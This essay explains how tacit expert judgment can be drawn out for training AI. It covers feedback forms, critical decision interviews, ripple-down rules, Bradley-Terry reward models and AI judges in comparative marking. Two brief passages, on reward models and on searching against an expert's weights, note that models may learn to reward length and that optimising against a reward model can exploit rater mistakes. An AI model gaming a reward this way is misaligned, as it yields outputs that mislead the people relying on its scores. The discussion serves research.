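The effect is therefore real but depends heavily on timing. Schooler (2014), one of its discoverers, calls it "sometimes difficult to replicate". The effect may matter less for rating AI outputs than for eyewitnesses, because a rater can usually look at the output again. The risk is greater when experts judge from memory, as when a therapist assesses a recorded conversation she heard an hour ago.

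### When explaining does no harm, or helps

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, blamed many inaccurate reports on the questions people were asked. They distinguished three levels of putting thoughts into words. At level 1, people say aloud what is already in their minds as words. At level 2, they translate something else they are attending to, such as an image, into words. At level 3, they have to think further, for example to pick out thoughts of a certain kind or explain why they did something. Thinking aloud stays within the first two levels and shouldn't change how people approach a task, but explaining is level 3 and can change it.

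Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011), in *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?*, tested this by pooling 94 studies that compared people who talked while working with people who worked in silence. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on performance (a correlation of −0.03). Describing or explaining did affect performance, as the theory predicts, but on average people performed better. Both took extra time.

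This result seems to contradict the jam study, probably because the tasks are different. Someone who has to justify each step of a puzzle is likely to catch mistakes. Choosing a jam has no steps to check, so the reasons people give are more likely to introduce new considerations than to correct errors. A doctor checking a dosage calculation is doing something more like solving the puzzle, while an editor judging whether a paragraph sounds right is doing something more like choosing a jam.

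Thinking aloud is safer than explaining, but it may reveal little about an expert's reasoning. Ericsson and Simon note that frequently repeated thought processes tend to become automatic, leaving few or no intermediate steps to report. This fits de Groot's transcripts, in which grandmasters and weaker players sounded much alike.

Asking for reasons can also make raters more careful. In *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016), McDonnell, Lease and colleagues paid online workers to judge whether web pages were relevant to a search. In one version of the task, workers also had to paste two or three sentences from the page to support each judgment. The researchers ignored the pasted sentences and compared the judgments with those of trained assessors.

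| | Judgment only | Judgment with an excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single worker | 65% | 80% |
| Accuracy of five workers combined | 86% | 92% |
| Agreement between workers (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Average time, experienced workers | 27 seconds | 29 seconds |

This is a large gain for two seconds' work, but much of it may have come from stopping people from clicking without reading. Paid strangers have more reason to skip the reading than a doctor who takes the task seriously. Experts may also need more extra time. *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020) mentions an earlier project in which marking supporting passages doubled the time that trusted annotators needed.

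An excerpt also differs from an explanation because the worker only has to point to a passage, and software can confirm that the passage is on the page. A second worker can then use the excerpt to check the judgment. When McDonnell and colleagues tried this, reviewers corrected 82% of the first workers' mistakes and introduced no new ones.

In an earlier pilot by the same team, the workers' judgments agreed with each other and with those of one of the researchers, but not with the official judgments for the same pages. The official assessors had left no reasons, so the team never found out why they had judged the pages as they did. It gave up on that set of judgments and used another.

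### What to ask on a feedback form, and in what order

For an expert who judges largely by recognition, a developer should record the verdict before asking anything about it. A reasonable form would have four steps:

1. The expert gives a verdict and rates how strongly she holds it. The software saves both, and nothing she enters later can overwrite them.
2. With the whole case still on the screen and her choice clearly marked, she highlights whatever most affected her. She can also select "nothing I can point to".
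3. She answers the question "What did you notice?" in a sentence or two, or leaves it blank.
4. She says whether she still holds her verdict. If she has changed her mind, the software saves a second verdict beside the first.

Keeping both answers visible should prevent the kind of mix-up that Wu produced by showing only one. The option to point to nothing matters because an expert who has to give a reason will probably give one. In McDonnell and colleagues' study, workers used a similar option for about 10% of pages, where the text didn't support their judgment.

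"What did you notice?" is a better question than "Why is this answer better?" because the expert may remember what she noticed. Skilled interviewers often avoid "why" for the same reason. It is also better than "Did the tone affect you?", since she could answer yes only because tone seems like something that would affect her. The form should include the question right after each case, because by the end of a long session she will have forgotten most individual cases and will tend to offer a general theory of how she judges.

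Experts are asked for a second verdict because reflection sometimes catches mistakes. A doctor might approve an answer, highlight the line about dosage, and only then see that the dose is wrong. The developer shouldn't assume that the revised verdict is better, but can use cases with known outcomes to check whether an expert's changes of mind are usually improvements.

Asking for reasons first makes sense when the work has explicit steps, as in checking a calculation or a contract, and when raters may not be reading carefully. The workers in the relevance study knew that every judgment would need an excerpt, so a surprise request after the verdict might not make people as careful. A compromise is to tell experts that they will have to highlight something in a random selection of cases, but not which ones until they have given their verdicts. Some may still prepare reasons in advance, but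 they have less incentive to do it for every case.

A developer who can't tell whether experts on a task should give their verdict before or after their reasons can randomly assign cases with known outcomes to one order or the other. If verdicts are right 80% of the time in one order and 75% in the other, the developer would need about 1,100 verdicts in each order for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Few experts will judge that many test cases, so the developer would have to pool results across experts, and could miss that one of them judges much better when not asked for reasons.

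## How much can skilled interviewing bring out?

A feedback form gets a sentence or two from an expert about what she noticed. A trained interviewer with at least an hour can draw out much more. Many of the methods for these interviews date from the 1970s and 1980s, when AI researchers tried to build programs from experts' knowledge.

These programs, called expert systems, consisted largely of if-then rules. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977), the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum described the work of the knowledge engineer, who drew knowledge out of an expert and turned it into a working program. Drawing it out was the slow step, and the field came to call this the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Richards explains in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (2009) that experts were often too busy or unwilling to help, and that those who did help couldn't put into words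 everything relevant that they knew. A 1986 workshop on the problem, planned for about 40 specialists, attracted some 120 papers.

Even a cooperative expert could mislead the engineer without meaning to. The engineer models what the expert says, but the expert's description may differ from how she pictures the problem, and that picture may differ from how she solves it. A program can therefore match the interview perfectly and still judge badly.

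### Going back over one incident

The critical decision method, which Gary Klein and his colleagues developed in their work with fire commanders, deals with this by keeping the expert focused on a single real event. It is one form of cognitive task analysis, a family of methods for finding out what people notice, know and decide while they do a task. Suppose an interviewer uses the method with a nurse who phoned a doctor at night about a premature baby whose monitor readings were normal.

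1. **Choose an incident.** The interviewer asks for a case in which the nurse's skill made a difference, and she tells the story once without interruption.
2. **Build the timeline.** The interviewer tells the story back, and she corrects it and fills in times. It may turn out that she stopped at the cot twice before she phoned.
3. **Find the decision points.** These are the moments when she could have acted differently or when her view of the situation changed. Her first stop at the cot may be one, although she did nothing.
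4. **Probe for cues.** The interviewer asks what she saw at each point and what she expected to happen next. She might recall that the baby looked slightly grey and hadn't fussed when she changed him.
5. **Ask what a novice would have missed.** She might answer that a new nurse would have been pleased to have such a quiet baby.

The last question is useful because experts tend to leave out what seems obvious to them, and imagining a beginner helps them notice some of it.

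In a 1993 study, Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter used the method with 17 experienced neonatal intensive care nurses. The nurses had often attributed their judgments to intuition, but when probed they named many specific signs that a baby was becoming ill. Of the 70 cues they had used across the incidents, 25 were not in the existing medical or training literature.

That is a lot of new material from 17 people, but it doesn't show that all 25 cues are good ones. The nurses picked incidents in which they thought they had helped, so the study left out babies who showed the same signs and were fine. *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995) shows why that omission matters. It used the method with 14 experienced and 5 less experienced nurses to study the early signs of necrotizing enterocolitis, a dangerous bowel disease. The signs are small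 changes that are all likely to appear at some point during any baby's stay. Experienced nurses follow them over time and look for clusters. A novice with only the list could end up raising the alarm about nearly every baby on the ward.

Researchers still use the method for this kind of problem. *Using the Delphi technique and critical decisions method* (2026) describes using interviews to model how nurses recognise sepsis, as the basis for realistic training scenarios.

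### Comparing three cases at a time

Some experts can tell cases apart but can't say how they differ. An interview method called the repertory grid helps them find the words. The American psychologist George Kelly devised it in the 1950s to study how people see one another. The interviewer shows the expert three cases and asks how two of them are alike and different from the third. Her answer gives a scale with two ends, which Kelly called a construct. She then rates every case on that scale, and the interviewer repeats the process with another three cases.

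Suppose a therapist has scored five chatbot replies to distressed users, A to E, but can't say what she is scoring them on. Shown A, B and C, she says that A and C stay with what the person said, while B hurries to fix it. Shown B, C and E, she says that B and C sound like a person and E sounds like a leaflet. She rates all five replies on both constructs:

| Reply | Hurries to fix (1) to stays with the person (5) | Leaflet (1) to person (5) | Her original score (1 to 5) |
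|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| E | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The ratings on the first construct differ from her original scores by a total of 2 points, and those on the second by 9 (2 for A, 3 for B, 1 each for C and D, and 2 for E). Hurrying therefore seems to predict her scores better than sounding like a leaflet does, even if she would have mentioned the leaflet first when asked for her reasons. Five replies are far too few to confirm this, because an expert who produces a dozen constructs will probably hit on one that fits five scores by luck. A developer would need to test the construct on new replies before considering it as a rubric criterion.

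The grid can only capture cues that the therapist can name. It also depends on which cases the interviewer happens to put together. If all five replies had been equally patient, hurrying would never have come up.

### What chick sexers were looking at

Commercial egg producers want to separate male from female chicks within hours of hatching, before they spend money feeding the males. The sexes look almost identical at that age. Professional sexers squeeze open the vent under the tail and look at a pinhead-sized bump called the bead. They sort about 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy. According to Horsey's *The art of chicken sexing* (2002), sexers say they often have no idea how they decide.

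Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, tried to find out what the sexers saw. Biederman had looked at published pictures of the two sexes on and off for almost two decades without working out the difference. The researchers then watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, and asked him to circle the part of each picture that mattered. Once they knew where to look, they found a simple difference in the shape of the bead, which is convex in males and flat or concave in females. They sketched the two shapes for Carlson, who agreed that this was the difference.

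To test it, they asked 36 people with no experience of chick sexing to classify 18 pictures. Half of them then spent about a minute reading a sheet that explained how to find the bead. It described a male's bead as round, like a ball or a watermelon, and a female's as flat or like an upside-down pine tree. Everyone then classified the pictures again in a new order.

| Group | First attempt | Second attempt |
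|---|---|---|
| Novices who read the sheet | 60.5% | 84% |
| Novices who did not | 59% | 54% |
| Five professional sexers | 72% | not tested |

The novices who read the sheet also began to make the same mistakes as the professionals. The correlation between the two groups' accuracy across pictures rose from 0.21 before the novices read the sheet to 0.82 afterwards. This is better evidence than the score alone that the sheet described something the professionals were using.

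The comparison was unusually hard on the professionals because the pictures' original author had chosen them to show rare and difficult types. It is therefore weak evidence that a minute's reading can replace years of practice, though people sometimes tell the story that way. When Biederman and Shiffrar weighted the results by how common each type is, the professionals' expected accuracy rose to 84% and the instructed novices' to 90%. The professionals also normally handle a live chick and can change the pressure on an ambiguous bead to see its shape better.

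Accuracy of 90% is also too low to be useful to a hatchery. One employer in the 1960s paid sexers 1 cent for each correct bird and charged them 35 cents for each mistake. At 99.4%, the average of the professionals' reported best performance, a sexer would earn $7.84 per 1,000 chicks. At 90%, she would owe $26. The professionals estimated that they reached 95% accuracy after about ten weeks but needed over three years to reach their best, mostly to learn rare types in which the usual contrast is hard to see. The sheet gave novices the rule for ordinary chicks but left out most of what the professionals learned in those later years.

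The sexers also understood their skill better than the legend suggests. They knew that they were looking at the bead, and some described males as "round" and females as "pointy". But none of them recalled seeing a simple diagram of the contrast during training, when they sorted live birds while an expert checked the results. Carlson mainly showed where to look, and people who weren't sexers then worked out the description.

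### Saying only what is different about this case

Ripple-down rules require even less from the expert. Paul Compton and R. Jansen developed them in the late 1980s, after struggling to maintain an expert system at the Garvan Institute in Sydney that added comments to patients' laboratory reports. They had noticed that experts who gave reasons were justifying a conclusion, and that the justification changed with the context. They therefore stopped trying to extract a complete set of rules in advance. Instead, the expert reviews real cases as they come in and steps in only when the system gets one wrong.

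Richards illustrates this with a toy system for naming animals, which so far has two rules:

- If it croaks, it is a frog.
- Otherwise, if it has black spots, it is a leopard.

A toad arrives. It croaks, has black spots and short back legs, and reproduces in water. The first rule applies, so the system labels it a frog. The expert says that it is a toad, and the software brings up the frog for which she wrote the rule. She now has to pick something that distinguishes the two animals. Reproducing in water won't do, because the frog does that too. She picks the short back legs, and the software adds an exception:

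- If it croaks, it is a frog.
  - Except that if it has short back legs, it is a toad.
- Otherwise, if it has black spots, it is a leopard.

The exception applies only to animals that the first rule has already labelled as frogs, so it can't change how the leopards are labelled. The software still labels the original frog correctly. It stores the toad with the new rule for comparison when that rule fails.

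The expert could have chosen the black spots instead. Her rule would then have classified the toad correctly but misclassified the next spotted frog, and she would have had to add another exception. In practice, experts usually seem to arrive at a precise enough rule after two or three cases.

Compton and Jansen argued that experts never explain how they reach a conclusion. That seems too strong, since Carlson could show where he was looking. But their method works whether or not they are right, because a stated difference only has to separate the cases correctly, even if it isn't what produced the expert's verdict.

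The method has worked well commercially. By 2009, a system of this kind had processed about 30 million patient reports, using around 100 sets of rules built by 14 pathology laboratories. Experts could add a rule in about a minute, even when the system already had thousands. Researchers also used a version to capture how people fly a simulated aircraft, a skill that Richards considers too subconscious for interviews to bring out.

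The main weakness of ripple-down rules is that the expert can choose only from features the system records. If nobody had entered the length of the toad's legs, the expert couldn't have used it. Laboratory reports suit the method well because they already consist of named measurements. But an editor who thinks a paragraph sounds wrong might find no relevant feature on the list, and somebody would have to think of one before she could select it.

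### Do experts leave out 70% of their decisions?

When experts describe a complex task without help, they leave out about 70% of the decisions they make, according to Yates, Feldon and Clark in *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills*. Advocates of cognitive task analysis often quote a figure like this, but the studies usually behind it are small and concern surgical procedures, so it may not hold for experts in general.

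For *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (2012), Clark, Pugh and colleagues asked ten trauma surgeons how to insert an emergency shunt in the thigh. The shunt is a tube that keeps blood flowing through a damaged artery. Four surgeons described the procedure from memory, and five did so with instruments and visual aids in front of them. The researchers picked the tenth at random and interviewed that surgeon using cognitive task analysis. Surgeons who described the procedure unaided left out nearly 70% of the necessary decision steps.

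The result depends heavily on who decided which steps were necessary. An eleventh surgeon approved the final description from the cognitive task analysis, and if that description was also the standard for comparison, the interviewed surgeon was bound to score well. Some of the "omissions" could also be steps that other surgeons handle differently. The same study found the interview about 70% more complete and accurate than the other descriptions, a separate result that is easy to confuse with the first.

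Sullivan and colleagues (2014), in *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations of experts*, had a better standard of comparison. They filmed three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, which opens an emergency airway through the neck, and recruited three other surgeons to help establish the full list of steps. On average, the teachers left out 51% of the action steps and 73% of the decision steps, the latter close to the earlier figure. But the list contained only five decision steps, so the 73% represents about 11 omissions out of a possible 15 across the three teachers. In earlier research of the same type, three surgeons teaching colonoscopy omitted 57%, 75% and 62% of the decision points.

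These results are strong evidence that surgeons leave out a lot when they teach, but they don't show that the surgeons were unable to describe the missing steps. When Sullivan and colleagues interviewed their three experts, prompting raised the average number of steps described from 20 out of 46 to 31. Good questions therefore brought out much of the missing knowledge, though the average expert still left out about a third of the steps. Interviewing several experts should recover some of the rest.

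There is no good reason to apply the 70% figure to a doctor who dislikes an AI's answer or an editor who prefers one draft to another. Researchers could calculate it for surgery because a surgical procedure has steps they can list and count. Nobody has a complete list of what goes into an editor's preference, so nobody can calculate what share of it her explanation leaves out.

People generally learn more when they are taught what the interviews bring out. Feldon and Stowe, in *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts*, report that training based on cognitive task analysis consistently works better than training based on experts' unaided explanations. They add that earlier studies usually changed the design of the teaching along with its content, so some of the benefit may have come from better-designed lessons.

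### What it costs, and what it still misses

A critical decision interview usually takes an hour or two, and somebody then has to analyse the transcript. Suppose each one takes an hour of the expert's time and five hours of the analyst's. Covering 1,000 AI answers would take 6,000 hours, which is too many for routine feedback. Twenty interviews about well-chosen answers would take 120 hours, and the cues they uncovered might apply to the other 980. *Applied Cognitive Task Analysis (ACTA) Methodology* (1997) describes a streamlined set of interviews for people who lack the resources for the full process. Developers can also have a language model infer rules from experts' past decisions, which takes less of the experts' time but has its own problems.

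The best answers to ask about are probably those where the expert's verdict was strong and surprising, especially if later evidence proved her right. Asking only about her successes would repeat the weakness of the nurse study, so the interviewer should also ask about cases that looked the same to her but turned out differently.

Interviews are better at finding cues than at finding how experts combine them. The nurses could name the signs of bowel disease, but a usable rule would also need to include how many signs matter, in what order and over how many hours. Experts may not know this, and people are generally poor at describing how much weight they give each cue. Statistical analysis of experts' verdicts is a more promising way to find out.

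With some skills, an interviewer has almost nothing to start from. Carlson could at least circle the bead, but the radiologists who sensed cancer after seeing a mammogram for half a second mostly couldn't point to where it was. More patient questioning is unlikely to help there, but the radiologists can still give thousands of verdicts for someone else to analyse.

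## What can be learned from verdicts alone?

If an expert repeatedly picks the better of two outputs, simple statistics can turn her choices into a score for each output. A model trained on those choices can then score outputs she has never seen, and its scores are sometimes more accurate than her own judgments.

### From choices to scores

In 1927, the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a way to measure qualities that have no natural unit, such as the seriousness of a crime. He assumed that an item makes a slightly different impression each time someone considers it, and that a judge who compares two items picks whichever makes the stronger impression at that moment. How often the judge picks each item then shows how far apart they are, from about half the time when they are almost equal to nearly always the same one when they are far apart. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning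 with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) notes that researchers have since used paired comparisons to rank consumer products and work out social hierarchies.

Most people now use a close relative of Thurstone's method, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. If a and b are the scores of items A and B, then:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

A gap of 0 gives A a 50% chance of winning, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding 10 to every score leaves these chances unchanged because they depend only on the gaps.

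Suppose an editor compares drafts A and B four times and picks A three times. She also compares B and C four times and picks B three times. For A to have a 75% chance of being picked over B, its score must be higher by the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.10. The same gap separates B from C. If B's score is 0, A's is 1.10 and C's is −1.10, a gap of 2.20. The model therefore predicts that the editor would pick A over C 90% of the time, although she has never compared them.

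Now suppose she compares A and C once and picks C. No scores fit all nine choices exactly, so the software finds the scores that make the full set most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. A's score falls to 0.34 and C's rises to −0.34. This one choice, which might have been a slip, lowers the predicted chance that she would pick A over C from 90% to 66%.

Ranking the drafts by the share of comparisons each one won would have given the same order here, since A won three of five, B four of eight and C two of five. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) describes a 2024 comparison in which this method and Bradley-Terry performed almost identically when judges had compared every pair. It adds that Bradley-Terry did slightly better when judges had compared only some pairs, probably because it accounts for the strength of each item's opponents.

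### What a reward model does with the choices

A reward model usually relies on the same formula. The difference is that a neural network calculates each score from the text of the request and the answer, so it can also score answers that nobody has judged. For each human choice, training applies a penalty, or loss:

loss = −ln[1 / (1 + exp(−(score of chosen answer − score of rejected answer)))]

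The loss is 0.69 if the network gives both answers the same score, 0.13 if it scores the chosen answer 2 points higher, and 2.13 if it scores the chosen answer 2 points lower. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss over all the choices.

Each choice affects the scores in proportion to how unexpected it was. A choice the network had given a 12% chance pushes the two scores apart about seven times as hard as one it had given 88%. This is useful if the expert noticed something the network's predictions did not reflect, but it also means that an accidental click can have a large effect.

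The network can pick up cues nobody has named, such as a rhythm an editor prefers. But if the answers she prefers happen to be longer, the network may learn to reward length. This mistake becomes more serious once developers train another AI to get high scores from the network.

### How little one choice tells a developer

A choice between two answers provides at most one bit of information. Identifying the correct ranking of 100 answers takes about 525 bits, so even an expert who never made a mistake would need to make at least 525 choices. If each choice had a 15% chance of being wrong, it would provide at most 0.39 bits, and the minimum would rise to about 1,350 choices. At three minutes per choice, that is about 67 hours of the expert's time.

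Developers rarely need a complete ranking, but they usually want to know what the expert is responding to. A single choice is poor evidence of that. If two medical answers differ in length, tone and recommended dose, any of these could explain the doctor's preference.

A developer with little expert time can learn more from each choice by using pairs that differ in only one respect, which show whether that respect matters. Asking whether a preference is strong or slight takes only a moment and raises the maximum information per choice from one bit to two. The developer can also skip obvious pairs, since a choice predictable with 95% confidence carries only about 0.29 bits. Records of the expert's ordinary work may supply further verdicts without taking more of her time.

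### Comparative judgment in schools

Schools and exam boards have a lot of experience with unexplained choices. In comparative judgment, teachers pick the better of two pieces of student work, and software turns many such choices into scores. In *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking* (Walland and Benton, 2026), examiners were told that gut reaction was fine and that they didn't need to justify their decisions. Fifteen examiners each judged 100 pairs drawn from 150 English essays, so each essay appeared in 20 comparisons.

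The researchers removed one examiner's choices because they fitted so badly with everyone else's. This kind of check doesn't require anyone to explain their choices, but it only finds people who disagree with the group, and those people may be right.

Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, reanalysed 101 sets of comparisons, about three quarters of them from education. They calculated reliability in two ways. Scale separation reliability estimates how much of the spread in scores reflects real differences between the items and not measurement error:

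reliability = (variance of scores − average squared standard error) ÷ variance of scores

For example, if the scores have a variance of 4 and the average squared standard error is 0.4, the reliability is 0.9. The median across the 101 sets was 0.91. The other method splits the judges at random into two groups, calculates scores from each group's choices and correlates them. Its median was 0.79. This figure is easier to interpret but somewhat too low, because each group provides only half the data.

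An earlier analysis of 49 school assessments, which Kinnear and colleagues discuss, found that each item had to appear in 10 to 14 comparisons for a reliability of 0.70 and in 26 to 37 for 0.90. For 100 essays, this means 500 to 700 pairwise comparisons for 0.70 and 1,300 to 1,850 for 0.90. Kinnear and colleagues themselves conclude that ten comparisons per item are generally enough.

More comparisons don't help much if the judges want different things. In three studies where members of the public compared coffees, ice creams or pizzas, scale separation reliability stayed below 0.8 even with over 100 comparisons per item.

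Some of the highest reliability figures come from adaptive comparative judgment, in which software uses the results so far to pair items that seem close in quality. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, reported a reliability of 0.97 for 564 geography essays. Adaptive pairing avoids wasting choices on pairs with a clear winner, but Tom Bramley, a researcher at Cambridge Assessment, objected that it inflates the reliability figure. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed in simulations that it can produce values above 0.8 from random choices.

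Suppose every judge chooses between essays by flipping a coin. Some essays win their first few comparisons by luck, and the software then pairs them mostly with other early winners. That leaves few comparisons with early losers that could show the two groups to be equally good. The scores spread out, and the reliability formula counts much of that spread as real differences in quality.

The inflation also appears in real data. Kinnear and colleagues found an average reliability of 0.92 in adaptive studies and 0.85 in non-adaptive ones with similar numbers of comparisons per item. In one adaptive exercise with English exam essays, researchers corrected the reported reliability from 0.97 to 0.84. A non-adaptive exercise had a reliability of only 0.72, but its scores agreed slightly better with other measures of the students' work.

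### When AI does the comparing

Some schools now leave most of these choices to language models. No More Marking, a British company that runs comparative judgment for schools, recommends that AI make 90% of the choices and teachers 10%. The company's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* reports that, on about 70,000 pieces of writing from 177 secondary schools, AI judges agreed with 83% of teachers' 133,983 choices. Two teachers typically agree about 85% of the time, according to *The black box of AI assessment* by Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026), who both work for the company. In an earlier trial, AI agreed with 81% of teachers' choices, compared with 87% agreement between teachers in a previous assessment, according to Schools Week's *Using AI to judge writing could revolutionise assessment*.

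The AI judges therefore seem nearly as good as a second teacher at predicting what a teacher will choose. No More Marking adds that all the biggest disagreements were human errors, such as a teacher being misled by bad handwriting. That may be true, but the company sells the service and its own staff decided who was wrong.

The evidence that AI judges respond to quality is weaker. They agree with each other more than teachers do, but Christodoulou and Wheadon point out that judges that only measured length would also agree more. The company also found that AI scores rise as children get older, as you would expect from a good measure of writing, but older children also tend to write more.

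In related work, the University of Cambridge's *AI in university assessment* found that AI marks were too sensitive to length and range of vocabulary, and that AI and human markers agreed on the degree band only 35% to 63% of the time, depending on the university. The AI in that project gave marks, which may be harder than choosing between two pieces of work. No More Marking's *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?* says that language models made big, inexplicable errors when they marked single pieces against a rubric, and did much better when they compared pairs.

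*SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, describes similar evidence from a study in which attorneys judged answers at several levels of quality. Their choices between pairs of answers recovered the order of the levels almost perfectly, while their rubric scores barely did. An AI grader also matched the attorneys' rankings better when it compared pairs. But on US exams, an AI judge that compared pairs with a rubric did about as well as one that used the rubric to grade each answer separately. AI judges can also be biased towards longer answers or towards whichever answer comes first.

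Agreement with people is also a poor test if the people don't agree among themselves. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), the average correlation between two human markers' rankings of short physics essays was only 0.054. Showing AI models some example essays brought their marks closer to the human average, but didn't bring their rankings closer to the human ones.

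A developer who uses several AI judges can weight them by how reliable they seem. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extends the Bradley-Terry model to estimate each judge's reliability along with the scores, using only the judges' comparisons. This worked better than weighting the judges equally, but it can't detect a bias that all the judges share.

### Why a model of an expert can beat the expert

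A simple model of an expert's verdicts can be more accurate than the expert. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) used 29 clinical psychologists' ratings of how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. The psychologists based their ratings on the patient's scores on 11 scales of a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weights for the 11 scores that best reproduced the ratings. He didn't use the patients' actual diagnoses to build these models, but 25 of the 29 models predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologists they imitated.

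The lens model equation explains how this can happen:

r = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

It describes how an expert's accuracy depends on her use of a set of measured cues. A linear formula multiplies each cue by a weight and adds the results.

| Term | What it measures | Typical psychologist |
|---|---|---|
| r | Correlation between the expert's judgments and the truth | 0.28 |
| Re | How well the best linear formula predicts the truth | 0.46 |
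| Rs | How well a linear formula predicts the expert's judgments | 0.77 |
| G | Correlation between the predictions of those two formulas | 0.68 |
| C | Correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained | 0.08 |

The first part of the equation is the accuracy that comes from weighing the cues sensibly. For the typical psychologist, it is 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.77, or about 0.24. The second part, about 0.045, is the accuracy that comes from anything else, such as noticing that two scores matter only in combination. Together they give an accuracy of about 0.28, allowing for rounding.

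A linear model of the psychologist is perfectly consistent, so Rs becomes 1 and the first part rises to 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. The second part disappears, because the model can't reproduce anything nonlinear. The model does slightly better than the psychologist overall, because it gains about 0.07 by removing her inconsistency and loses about 0.045 by removing her more complicated insights.

The improvement is small, and averaging the judgments of all 29 psychologists did better, with a correlation of 0.35. A linear model of that average scored 0.33, because averaging had already removed most of the noise, so modelling mainly removed the psychologists' insights. A developer with several experts may therefore gain more from averaging their verdicts than from modelling one of them, though every expert then has to judge every case. The models needed much less of the psychologists' time. When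 Goldberg built each model from a tenth of the profiles, 72% of the models were still more accurate on the rest than the psychologists they were based on.

Replacing an expert with a model of her own judgments is known as bootstrapping. Dawes wrote in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that he knew of only one published case in which the model did not outperform the expert. In that case, loan officers correctly classified 74% of firms as solvent or heading for bankruptcy, while linear models of the officers classified 72% correctly. The result reversed when Goldberg rescaled some skewed financial ratios, after which 72% of the models were more accurate than the officers they were based on.

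Dawes also gives reason to doubt that bootstrapping captures much that is specific to the expert. He predicted how University of Oregon faculty would rate graduate students by adding three measures from their applications with equal weights. The sum had a correlation of 0.48 with the faculty ratings, compared with 0.19 for the admissions committee's ratings, although the committee's figure came from only 23 students. Some of the success of bootstrapping may therefore come from applying any reasonable weights consistently.

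Dawes cites a case of experts who gathered information well but combined it badly. Doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Their overall ratings of severity didn't predict how long the patients survived, but a statistical model that used the features the doctors had recorded did.

Linear models need cues that someone has already measured, which is a serious limitation when an editor can say only that a paragraph sounds wrong. A neural network can work from the text itself and learn combinations of cues, so it may keep some of the expert's insights that a linear model loses. However, it usually needs many more verdicts and can memorise the expert's mistakes. Neither model removes errors that the expert makes consistently, such as always approving an outdated dose.

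### Finding what the expert can only recognise

An expert may recognise excellent work without being able to produce it or explain how to. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) gives a simple mathematical model of how a machine could use this knowledge. A piece of work has features, each either present (+1) or absent (−1), and its quality is the sum of these features, each multiplied by its true weight. The expert uses one set of weights, the tacit ones, to judge work, and another, the explicit ones, to explain her standards or try to design something good. Cunningham assumes that the tacit weights are correct and the explicit ones aren't.

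Suppose an editor's tacit weights are 3 for short sentences, −2 for an opening anecdote and 1 for a concrete example. If asked, she would say that all three improve an article, so she commissions one with all three. She reads it and scores it 3 − 2 + 1 = 2. She can tell that the article isn't very good, but she doesn't know why.

| Draft | Short sentences | Anecdote | Example | Her score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
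| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | −4 |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | 0 |

A computer can work out the editor's tacit weights from these three scores. Drafts 1 and 2 differ only in sentence length, and their scores differ by 6. Switching a feature from −1 to +1 changes the score by twice its weight, so the weight for short sentences is 3. Comparing drafts 1 and 3 in the same way gives a weight of 1 for the example. The anecdote's weight must then be −2 to match draft 1's score. The computer can then search all eight combinations and find that the best article has short sentences, an example and no anecdote. The editor would score it 6, although she has never seen such an article and wouldn't have thought to ask for one.

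In practice, verdicts are noisy, features interact, and nobody has a complete list of the features, so learning the weights would take far more than three scores. The assumption that the expert's tacit judgment is correct matters even more. If she is wrong about something, the search will favor work that exploits her mistake.

Cunningham calls the evidence for superhuman performance unclear. The closest example he gives is a project that used people's evaluations of summaries to train a model to write them. People preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time. This fits the idea that people can recognise better summaries than they can write, but the human writers may have been aiming for something different from what the evaluators wanted.

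### Teaching a model what investors find relevant

A study from the investment firm Bridgewater compared what experts could put into instructions with what a model could learn from their labels. Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, tested AI models on six routine tasks:

- deciding whether a news article is relevant to a senior investment professional
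- deciding whether a central bank document signals the direction of future interest rates
- deciding whether a research document helps answer an investor's question
- deciding whether a research document contains only recurring boilerplate or also some new analysis, and finding where the new analysis ends
- finding where the boilerplate begins in a document
- finding where the boilerplate begins in an email

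The investors found these tasks trivial but had trouble explaining how they did them. For example, they judged that an article about Donald Trump's claim to Greenland was irrelevant to US markets but that one about his threat of new tariffs on China was relevant, though both combined geopolitics and finance.

The researchers first gave leading AI models a plain description of each task. Bridgewater's experts then wrote fuller instructions and suggested changes to some tasks. One change was to sort articles into three groups instead of two: relevant and interesting, relevant but uninteresting, and irrelevant. This helped with stories such as a small company's stock market listing, which is clearly financial news but of little interest to an investor who follows whole economies.

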